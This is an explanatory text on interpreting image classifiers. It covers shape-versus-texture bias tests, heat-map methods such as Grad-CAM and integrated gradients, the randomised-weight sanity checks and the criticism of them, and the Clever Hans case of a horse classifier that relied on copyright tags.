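| ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Repainted ImageNet | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The paper's full title claims that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness, but these figures support a narrower claim. The network trained only on repainted pictures was 16 points less accurate than the ordinary network and had a slightly higher average corruption error. It did better on noise but worse on most kinds of blur and on JPEG compression. In a separate test of other distortions, it beat the ordinary network on almost everything except blur. Mixing both kinds of picture gave the clearest gain in robustness. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, in a network that had also trained for longer. That network was also a better starting point for locating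 objects in pictures, raising the score from 70.7 to 75.1.

Later comparisons haven't found a simple link between shape bias and accuracy either. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. On the cue-conflict images, the versions that went more by texture tended to be more accurate. Across different network designs, however, those that went more by shape did better.

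### What a forced choice measures

A cue-conflict image shows which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree. The network may follow a cue there because it is conspicuous, and might still recognise objects without that cue in ordinary photographs, where shape and texture agree. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore distinguish preference for a cue from reliance on it.

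The ratio also leaves out how often a network recognises either cue. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one network names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, while another names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%. A network can also raise its shape bias just by getting worse at recognising texture.

Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match the shape or the texture, but a large share of answers match neither. When Kim and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained CNNs with all their labels allowed, an average of 4% of answers matched the shape and 21% the texture. With a short list of permitted labels, the usual practice in this test, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias would be 16% with the full list and 40% with the short one, for the same networks and images.

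Burgert and colleagues also criticise the hybrids and the icons that people clicked on to answer. The texture photographs supply colour and pieces of contour as well as surface pattern. Style transfer spreads the texture over the white background too, which gives more evidence for the texture category than a real object would. The icons were silhouettes, which may have encouraged people to answer by shape.

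*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested the effect of the background by masking all the texture outside the object's outline. The mask raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures had raised it on the original hybrids. It should have made little difference if shape bias measured only how well a network represents shape.

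People also find many of the hybrids hard to read, as Geirhos and colleagues had noticed. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape in some images and the texture in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People may therefore have favored shape partly because they couldn't make out some of the textures.

### Removing one cue at a time

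Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a test of suppression, in which they weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy the network keeps:

relative accuracy = accuracy with the cue suppressed / accuracy on the original pictures

The researchers used 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the contour of an ear. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly spares edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, with written category names in place of icons and a button for pictures they couldn't recognise.

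| Relative accuracy (%) | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, with no inherent bias towards texture, and that modern training reduces their reliance on local shape. A separate check over all 1,000 ImageNet categories found the same order of reliance for 88% of them. Exceptions with unusually low reliance on local shape included zebras, spider's webs and stone walls. Networks trained on satellite pictures depended more on texture, and several trained on medical pictures depended heavily on colour.

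The columns for shape and texture are hard to compare, however, because the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one in the comparison left about half of the texture in place, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The shuffle could therefore lower a network's accuracy more only because it removes more of the cue it targets. They acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue without eliminating it.

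Shuffling also adds straight edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied only the edges from an 8-by-8 shuffle onto the unshuffled picture. The ResNet-50 with basic training scored 54% on these pictures and 7% on the shuffled ones. The added edges alone accounted for a large part of the loss, and scrambling the pieces lowered the score further.

Burgert and colleagues disagree with Geirhos and colleagues partly over what counts as texture and what counts as shape. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would call the contours of those bottles local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that depends on small pieces of an object but often doesn't need their arrangement, since ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3-by-3 shuffle. The suppression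 test weakens the idea that the network needs fine surface pattern. It also found that people barely needed the overall arrangement in these photographs either, which complicates the account of human vision.

### A network on which the two tests disagree

A network can have a shape bias of 0% and still rely on shape. Suppose a network adds up the points for each animal and names the one with the highest total, provided that total is at least 2. A clear outline adds 3 points. A texture adds 1 point if it covers only the animal and 4 if it fills the whole picture. If every test picture combines one animal's clear outline with another animal's texture filling the whole picture, the network always picks the texture, 4 to 3, and its shape bias is 0%. But when the texture covers only the animal, the network can't name the animal without the outline.

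| Picture | Total for cat | Total for elephant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 | cat |
| Cat with texture removed | 3 | 0 | cat |
| Cat with shape scrambled | 1 | 0 | none |
| Cat outline, elephant skin everywhere | 3 | 4 | elephant |
| Cat outline, elephant skin inside it only | 3 | 1 | cat |

In the suppression test, removing texture doesn't reduce this network's accuracy, but removing shape eliminates it. In the cue-conflict test, the network always classifies by texture. Masking the background raises its shape bias from 0% to 100%, even though the network is unchanged. Each test correctly describes how the network handles the pictures in that test. The suppression test is more informative about ordinary photographs, and the cue-conflict test about objects with a misleading surface, such as a truck painted to look like foliage.

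Kim and colleagues tried to avoid both conflict and damage by showing each cue separately. They chose ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. For each picture they took the rank r of the correct label among the network's answers and averaged 1/r, so a label ranked first scores 1 and a label ranked hundredth scores 0.01. Texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. A weakness of this method is that the shape and texture scores come from different objects, so the balance between them depends partly on which objects the researchers picked.

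### Models that combine vision and language

A vision-language model connects an image network to a language model and answers questions about pictures. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the original cue-conflict images to a range of these models, including GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision. When the models had to choose from a list of labels, their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, well above ResNet-50 but below people. Changing only the wording of the question moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72%, so a shape-bias figure for such a model also depends on the question asked.

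Training with language seems to favour shape in image networks too. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift from texture to shape on its own cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues, using their separate cues, found a preference for shape in every version they tested of OpenCLIP, which learned from captions. But they found the same in DINOv2, another large image network, so captions may not be the only cause. OpenCLIP showed no consistent preference on the older hybrids.

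The results look worse when shape is the only cue. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 vision-language models on full-colour pictures and white silhouettes of the same objects. On 1,160 Pokémon (video-game creatures), GPT-4.1 fell from 79% on the pictures to 49% on the silhouettes, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78% to 23%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65% to 53%. The best open-weight model reached only 3% on the silhouettes. Baranwal and colleagues call this drop a "Texture Bias Cliff".

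The evidence doesn't fully support that name. A silhouette has no colour, background or inner contours, so the fall in accuracy can't be attributed to texture alone. Baranwal and colleagues also shrank every silhouette to at most 200 pixels, and they acknowledge that low resolution may explain some of the errors. In some cases, accuracy fell little or not at all. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 27% on Pokémon both in colour and in silhouette, and on a set of thin objects the open-weight models averaged 47.5% in colour and 46.5% in silhouette.

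The models also compare better with people than they first seem to. Baranwal and colleagues put dedicated fans at about 70% on silhouettes of first-generation Pokémon but near zero on later generations. The first generation makes up about a fifth of the test, so a fan would score roughly 14% overall, and five of the seven commercial models scored higher than that.

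## Heat maps of an image classifier, and the test with scrambled weights

The experiments on shape and texture measured a network's general tendencies over hundreds of altered pictures, but they can't explain why a classifier called one particular photograph a Pomeranian. For that, researchers usually draw a heat map. They have several ways of computing the scores behind it, and the resulting maps often disagree. Nobody has a correct map to compare them with, so Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried a simpler check. They scrambled a network's weights, destroying what it had learned, and found that some of its heat maps hardly changed.

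An ImageNet classifier computes a score S_c for each category c, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

Suppose there are only two categories, with scores of 5 for Pomeranian and 3 for tennis ball. The probability of Pomeranian is then 88%. It falls to 27% if either the Pomeranian score drops to 2 or the tennis-ball score rises to 6. A heat map of the probability therefore mixes evidence for one label with evidence for other labels, so it matters whether a method uses the score or the probability.

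### Covering the picture with a grey square

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether their classifier recognised objects or guessed from the surroundings. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct label, moved the square and repeated. The importance of position p is the loss in probability:

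importance(p) = P_c(whole picture) − P_c(picture with the square at p)

One photograph showed a Pomeranian and a tennis ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and the classifier's first choice became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, but the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the text on the car. In a third photograph, the classifier was sensitive to a dog, but the most active feature map responded to people's faces. Heat maps computed only from activations, like PilotNet's, can therefore highlight regions that matter little to the output.

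Covering part of a picture tests reliance more directly than the other methods here because it changes the input. But the grey square also adds a new object to the scene. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the square with random pixel values, which is no more natural. The method also misses interchangeable cues, such as the two ears in the dog-detector example, if the square covers only one at a time.

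The method runs the network once for each position of the square, plus once for the whole picture. Zeiler and Fergus's network took pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. A square 32 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time has 25 positions across and 25 down, or 625 in total. Moving it one pixel at a time would give 37,249 positions. The method doesn't need the network's weights, so outsiders can use it.

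### The gradient for every pixel

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scored all the pixels at once. Close to a given photograph, a network behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixel values:

S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b

Here I is the list of pixel values, and w is the gradient of the score at that photograph. A colour picture has three values per pixel, so each pixel has three gradients. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value of the three. If the gradients for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, the pixel scores 0.7. Computing the whole map takes one forward and one backward run of the network.

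They tested the maps by using them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition. Their network had learned only from labels, without the objects' positions. Allowed five guesses per photograph, it failed on 46.4% of photographs, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on positions. This shows that the gradient contains information about where an object is. It is weaker evidence that the map is faithful to what the network relies on. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and locate the boats poorly.

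Gradient maps also look speckled. A popular variant called guided backpropagation produces much cleaner pictures by changing what happens at each ReLU on the way back:

gradient passed down = gradient arriving, if it is positive and the unit is active; otherwise 0

The ordinary calculation only requires the unit to be active. A network with one input shows what the extra condition does:

y = 3·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x)

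For x = 1, the gradient is 3 − 2 = 1. Guided backpropagation discards the −2 and gives 3. If the signs of the two outer weights are reversed, the output falls as x rises and the gradient is −1, but guided backpropagation gives 2. If the weights were 3 and −3, the input would have no effect on the output, and guided backpropagation would still give 3. Its result mostly shows that active units connect the pixel to the output.

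### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, noticed that for a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation drew nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog". Their own method, Grad-CAM, works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where units respond to parts of objects and each grid still has the layout of the picture. It first averages the gradient of the score over each feature map A^k, which has Z positions:

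α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

This number is the feature map's weight for label c. The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative totals set to 0:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k·A^k)

Suppose the first feature map has an activation of 4 at one spot and the second has 0.5. For "cat", the maps' weights are 0.5 and −1, so the total is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the spot lights up. For "dog", the weights are −0.2 and 0.8, so the total is −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4 and the spot stays blank. Unlike PilotNet's formula, this calculation takes into account the layers between the feature maps and the output.

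Grad-CAM takes one forward run and part of a backward run, since the gradient only has to travel back to the last convolutional layer. The map is coarse. For VGG-16 it is a 14-by-14 grid, so each cell covers about 16 by 16 pixels of the photograph. To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the grid and multiplied it by the guided backpropagation map. They called the product Guided Grad-CAM.

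Selvaraju and colleagues judged faithfulness by comparing each method's maps with grey-square maps of 2,510 photographs. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking of regions and 0 means no relation, Grad-CAM scored 0.254, Guided Grad-CAM 0.261 and guided backpropagation 0.168. They concluded that their own methods, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, were more faithful. Both did score higher than guided backpropagation, but 0.254 is weak agreement, so someone who used Grad-CAM instead of the grey square would often reach a different conclusion about which regions matter.

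Grad-CAM helped researchers find a spurious cue in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was misclassifying female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the total number of pictures the same, a retrained network reached 90%. The retraining is better evidence than the maps that the first network relied on gender, though the maps suggested what to change.

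Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a cat and a dog, too slightly for people to notice, until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, was about 10⁻²⁰. Grad-CAM maps for the cat and dog labels still highlighted the right animals. Selvaraju and colleagues counted this as robustness, but it also means that a map can highlight the dog correctly when the network gives "boxer" almost no probability. A well-placed map for a label is therefore not evidence that the network would give that label.

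### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

For the network y = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at the input (1, 1), the plain gradient gave both inputs 0, while integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) gave each of them ½. For an input x and a baseline x′, Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of input i as:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the first factor is how far input i moves.

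Other baselines give other scores for the same network and the same input (1, 1):

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1/4, 1/4) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the path starts at (1/2, 0), the sum of the inputs reaches 1 after a third of the path, so both average gradients are ⅓. Since x₁ changes by only half as much as x₂, it scores ½ × ⅓ = 1/6, while x₂ scores 1/3. This makes x₂ appear twice as important, although the two inputs play identical roles in the network. If the path starts at (1, 0), the output is already at its maximum, so there is no change to divide between the inputs.

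The same thing happens with photographs. The usual baseline is a black image, so a black pixel equals its baseline value. The first factor in the formula is then 0, and the pixel scores 0 however much the network depends on it. If a network recognised a black cat by its fur, the blackest fur would score 0. A white baseline would cause the same problem for white objects.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives a network output close to 0 and contains no signal of its own. The second condition matters because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that it scores 0 for "elephant", and a map computed from that baseline might show traces of the microscope. A black image meets both conditions, though they acknowledge that random noise conveys an absence of objects just as well. They prefer black partly for the map's appearance, because it may show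 edges more cleanly.

They justified the rest of the method with axioms because they could not find an experiment that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network or an unnatural test picture. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single value and give different outputs, that value must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients break this axiom because they are 0 wherever the output has levelled off. Another, implementation invariance, requires equal scores for any two networks that always give equal outputs, however their units are arranged. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output from the baseline. An input that never affects the output must score 0, and if one network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores must be the same weighted sum of theirs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*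 (2022) lists the further property that shifting or stretching the scale of the inputs and baseline, with the network adjusted to match, leaves the scores unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether brightness runs from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1.

Many methods satisfy these axioms, one for each possible path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight path is the only one that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. The proof covers only single paths. If averages over several paths were allowed, Shapley values, the game-theory rule that switches inputs on one at a time, would also qualify. The proof also doesn't determine which baseline to choose, and the table shows how much that choice matters.

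A computer approximates the integral with an average over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5%, and they advise checking that the scores add up to the correct total. For the two-input network, 20 steps give a total of 0.9 instead of 1, so the check fails, while 200 steps give 0.99. Each step requires one forward and one backward run through the network.

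| Method | Runs of the network for one heat map |
|---|---|
| Grey square, 32 pixels wide, moved 8 at a time | 626 forward |
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, part of 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward, and as many backward |

Researchers have used the method to find at least one real fault, though in a network for chemistry. Several atoms in a molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours, which seemed wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the network's design, which failed to combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. The unexpected scores were useful here, but a map that matches expectations is harder to learn from, because an unfaithful method could produce it too.

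### Replacing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a heat map can help people find faults in a network only if it depends on what the network learned. A network's weights store everything it learned in training, so they replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained ImageNet classifier, with random numbers. They started with the layer closest to the output and worked back towards the input in 17 stages, until no trained weights remained. After each stage, they redrew the heat maps and compared them with the originals. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. They also ran the test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

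The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps at every stage, even when all the network's weights were random. Another of their examples was an X-ray of a child's hand, from a competition to estimate bone age. Guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and one with completely random weights.

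For integrated gradients, the result depends on how the maps are compared. The photograph showed a junco, a small bird, and its outline was still recognisable after several stages of scrambling. The maps from before and after scrambling were similar when the signs of the scores were ignored, but almost unrelated when the signs were kept, as soon as the top layers were random. Dropping the signs makes scores of 3, −2 and 1 identical to scores of −3, 2 and −1, even though whatever helped in one set hurt in the other. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave the same pattern of results.

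The other test shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7. A network can learn these labels only by memorising each picture. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks until they gave the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training pictures. On new pictures, these networks did no better than guessing. If a heat map looks the same for such a network as for a properly trained one, it can't be explaining how pictures relate to their labels. The researchers ran this test only on pictures of digits and clothes, not on ImageNet.

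Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated gradients maps changed mainly in sign and still showed the digit clearly. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully pass both tests.

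### Why an outline looks like an explanation

A digit remains visible under random weights partly because the method multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. Suppose a row of four pixels has two of black background and two on the stroke, with brightnesses of 0, 0, 0.9 and 1. Multiplying these by random gradients of 0.4, −0.7, −0.3 and 0.6 gives 0, 0, −0.27 and 0.6. Only the stroke gets nonzero scores, though the gradients contain no information about it. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the effect by multiplying pictures by random numbers. Integrated gradients multiplies by x_i − x′_i, the difference between the pixel and its baseline value, so with a black baseline it is also liable to copy the picture into the map.

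Convolution produces outlines in a different way. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 set of weights, a ReLU at every position, and an output that adds up the activations. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the weights that connect it to active units nearby. In an evenly coloured patch, the units around a pixel are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel in the patch has the same gradient. At an edge, only some units are active, so the gradient is different. The map therefore traces edges even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that something similar happens in networks with many layers.

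Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no network or training, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the heat maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, whose outline contains many of the strongest edges. A viewer who knows that the label is "junco" sees the bird's outline and takes it as the reason for the label. The viewer would find the picture just as convincing if the network had used the branch the bird was sitting on. Adebayo and colleagues warn of this kind of confirmation bias.

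Selvaraju and colleagues had already found that a more attractive heat map can be less informative. They showed online workers heat maps for photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which of the two each map depicted. With guided backpropagation, the workers were right 44% of the time, no better than guessing. With deconvolution, an older method that produces less attractive maps, they were right 53% of the time.

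### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the pictures, not the heat-map methods, may be responsible for some of the failures. A digit on a black background is the only thing in its picture. A trained network should respond to the digit, but so might a random one, because there is nothing else to respond to. Two similar maps could then both be correct. To remove this effect, they propose comparing the maps over several tasks t that could involve the same picture x:

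effect of training = Σ_t [map(x; network trained on t) − map(x; random network)] × Pr(t | x)

They then designed tasks in which the right map was known and should differ from a random network's map. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In another task, each picture paired two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from one group of categories. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures, as the plain gradient did, because it highlighted the relevant object in both tasks and its maps from random networks looked clearly different.

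This disproves the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. But Yona and Greenfeld compared example maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had shown to be unreliable. Their result also doesn't help a doctor tell from the bone-age map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a heat map must depend on the network, but they argue that a properly designed test of this is so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from mediocre ones.

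Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test as a ranking. Several of them helped to develop relevance propagation, a rival method that shares the output score out backwards through the layers and that does poorly on the test. Their mathematical points can be checked independently of that interest. The first concerns a common measure of similarity between images, SSIM, which compares two maps A and B patch by patch. It includes this factor:

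(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance, which measures how much the scores in the two patches rise and fall together. σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, identical patches score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.005. The test counts low similarity as success, so a method that produced new random noise each time would rank near the top. Gradients in ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which may explain part of their success on the test.

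The second point is about the order of the randomisation. If the lower layers, which are still intact, don't respond to the surface of a lake, the random layers above them receive no information about it, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16, randomised the rest, and found that lakes, skin and grass stayed unimportant while hats and the outlines of fish stayed important. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, randomising one layer left many of the 1,000 scores close to their original values, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

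This second argument is strong for the early stages of the test but weakens as the randomization reaches the bottom layers. It cannot explain why guided backpropagation produced the same map of a hand when every weight was random. But it does undermine the practice of ranking methods by how quickly their maps change.

Binder and colleagues also ran a test that altered the picture instead of the network. They replaced patches with blurred copies, in the order given by each heat map, and recorded how the output changed. Guided backpropagation and relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, almost the reverse of the earlier ranking. But blurring outlines removes information that almost any classifier needs, so a plain edge detector might also do well on this test. A method that passes one of these tests therefore still needs to be checked with the other.

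### Measuring faithfulness and robustness since then

Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, presents it as a way to catch methods that score well on other measures but don't depend on the network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier that produces its own heat maps. The maps changed greatly after randomisation, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The change shows that the maps depend on the weights, but it doesn't establish what the model sees, because Binder and colleagues proved that meaningless maps can also have low similarity to the originals.

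A more direct measure of faithfulness, usually called fidelity, removes groups of pixels and compares the damage with the scores. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, give the usual definition, in which S is a group of pixels, g(x)_i is the score of pixel i, and removed pixels take their values from a baseline image:

fidelity = correlation, over many groups S, between Σ_{i in S} g(x)_i and f(x) − f(x with S removed)

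For a model that computes x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the scores 1, 2 and 3 have perfect fidelity. Setting two inputs at a time to 0 lowers the output by 3, 4 or 5, which equals the sum of their scores, so the correlation is 1. Measuring fidelity again raises the problem of choosing a baseline, and the altered pictures may look like nothing the network has seen.

Robustness is a separate property. A map is robust if it stays nearly the same when the input changes slightly. The usual test adds a little noise to a picture and checks whether the map changes. Kiourti and colleagues criticise this test because the noise may also change the network's answer, in which case the map ought to change. In one of their examples, random changes of at most 0.05 per pixel caused misclassification about half the time, and changes of at most 0.06 did so 85% of the time. A map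 may therefore fail the test because it faithfully reflects a change in the network's behaviour.

Their alternative compares only pictures that the network itself treats alike. A picture x̃ counts as similar to x if it lies within a distance ρ and its score for the predicted label is within δ of the original. The measure is the average distance between the heat maps:

OSR(x) = average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖ over similar pictures x̃

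Lower values mean greater robustness. To find similar pictures, Kiourti and colleagues train a separate image-generating network for each photograph, so computing the measure takes far more computation than producing the maps it evaluates. A network can also give two inputs the same output for different reasons. The network min(1, x₁ + x₂) outputs 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and integrated gradients from (0, 0) correctly attributes the output only to x₁ in the first case and only to x₂ in the second. The limit ρ has to be small enough to exclude such pairs. An edge detector would probably do well on this measure, because similar pictures have similar edges.

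*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) returns to the random weights but compares the calculations behind the maps instead of the maps themselves. It treats a backward calculation as a set of routes from the output to the pixels, each with a probability. Suppose that two routes lead to one pixel. In the trained network they carry 90% and 10% of the credit, and in the random network 10% and 90%. The pixel gets the same total in both, so the heat maps match, although the credit has travelled differently. The paper measures the difference with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 1 for sets with no overlap:

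H = √(1 − Σ √(p·q))

Here p and q are the probabilities of the same route in the two networks. In the example, the sum is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so H is about 0.63. The paper's researchers applied this measure to networks with progressively randomised weights. It distinguished the trained calculation from the random one even where the heat maps remained similar. This qualifies the claim that such methods ignore what the network learned. A method can use the weights at every step and still produce a map from which a person cannot see their effect.

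## The horse classifier that relied on a photographer's tag

Heat maps have exposed at least one spurious cue that researchers had overlooked for years. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two programs that recognised horses about equally well and found that one relied on a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that people thought could do arithmetic but that was watching its trainer's reactions.

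### Two classifiers with nearly the same score

The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 pictures in 20 categories that researchers had long used to compare classifiers. One of the two programs was a convolutional neural network that had first trained on ImageNet and then on PASCAL photographs. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network. It scores a picture in four steps:

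1. Turn the picture grey and describe the edges in many small patches.
2. Compare each patch with 256 typical patterns found in the training pictures.
3. Average the comparisons over the whole picture, and also separately over three strips and four quarters.
4. Multiply the resulting numbers by trained weights and add them up.

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) first reported the case. It measured both programs by average precision, which is high if a program ranks pictures with a horse above those without one. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45% for horses and the neural network 81.60%. The gap was much wider over all 20 categories, 59.99% against 72.12%, so the older program did suspiciously well on horses.

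For a picture of a horse and rider, the neural network's heat map highlighted both, but the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the bottom left corner, where there was a copyright tag. The researchers then found similar tags in about a fifth of the collection's horse pictures, all from the same horse-themed website. Nobody seems to have noticed the tags in almost a decade of using the collection. The test pictures had them too, so relying on the tags raised the classifier's test score.

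### Dividing the score layer by layer

Both heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each one added. It then divides each unit's portion in the same way, until it reaches the pixels:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j, where z_ij = x_i·w_ij

Here R_j is the relevance unit j has already received, and z_ij is the amount unit i added to unit j's total. If there are no biases, the relevances in each layer add up to the output score.

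A network with two layers is enough to follow the calculation:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂), y = h₁ + 2h₂

If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, both middle units have an activation of 4 and the output is 4 + 8 = 12. So h₁ receives a relevance of 4 and h₂ receives 8. The inputs added 2 and 2 to the total of h₁, and 6 and −2 to the total of h₂:

| | From h₁ | From h₂ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2/4 × 4 = 2 | 6/4 × 8 = 12 | 14 |
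| x₂ | 2/4 × 4 = 2 | −2/4 × 8 = −4 | −2 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 12 |

These scores equal the gradients (7 and −2) multiplied by the inputs. This rule always gives that result in a ReLU network without biases, so it also gives no relevance to a pixel with a value of 0.

The basic rule can also produce huge scores. If two inputs add 5 and −4.9 to a unit that has a relevance of 1, their scores are 50 and −49. A common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to the size of the denominator. With a constant of 1, the scores shrink to about 4.545 and −4.455, but they add up to about 0.09 instead of 1, so most of the relevance is lost.

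Another family of rules treats positive and negative contributions separately. The simplest of these rules uses only the positive ones. In the two-layer network, it gives x₁ a score of 10 and x₂ a score of 2, so x₂ appears to support the output instead of opposing it. Changing the inputs doesn't settle which rule is better. Setting x₂ to 0 raises the output from 12 to 14, which matches the basic rule's score of −2, but setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 12 to 2, which matches the positive-only rule's score of 10.

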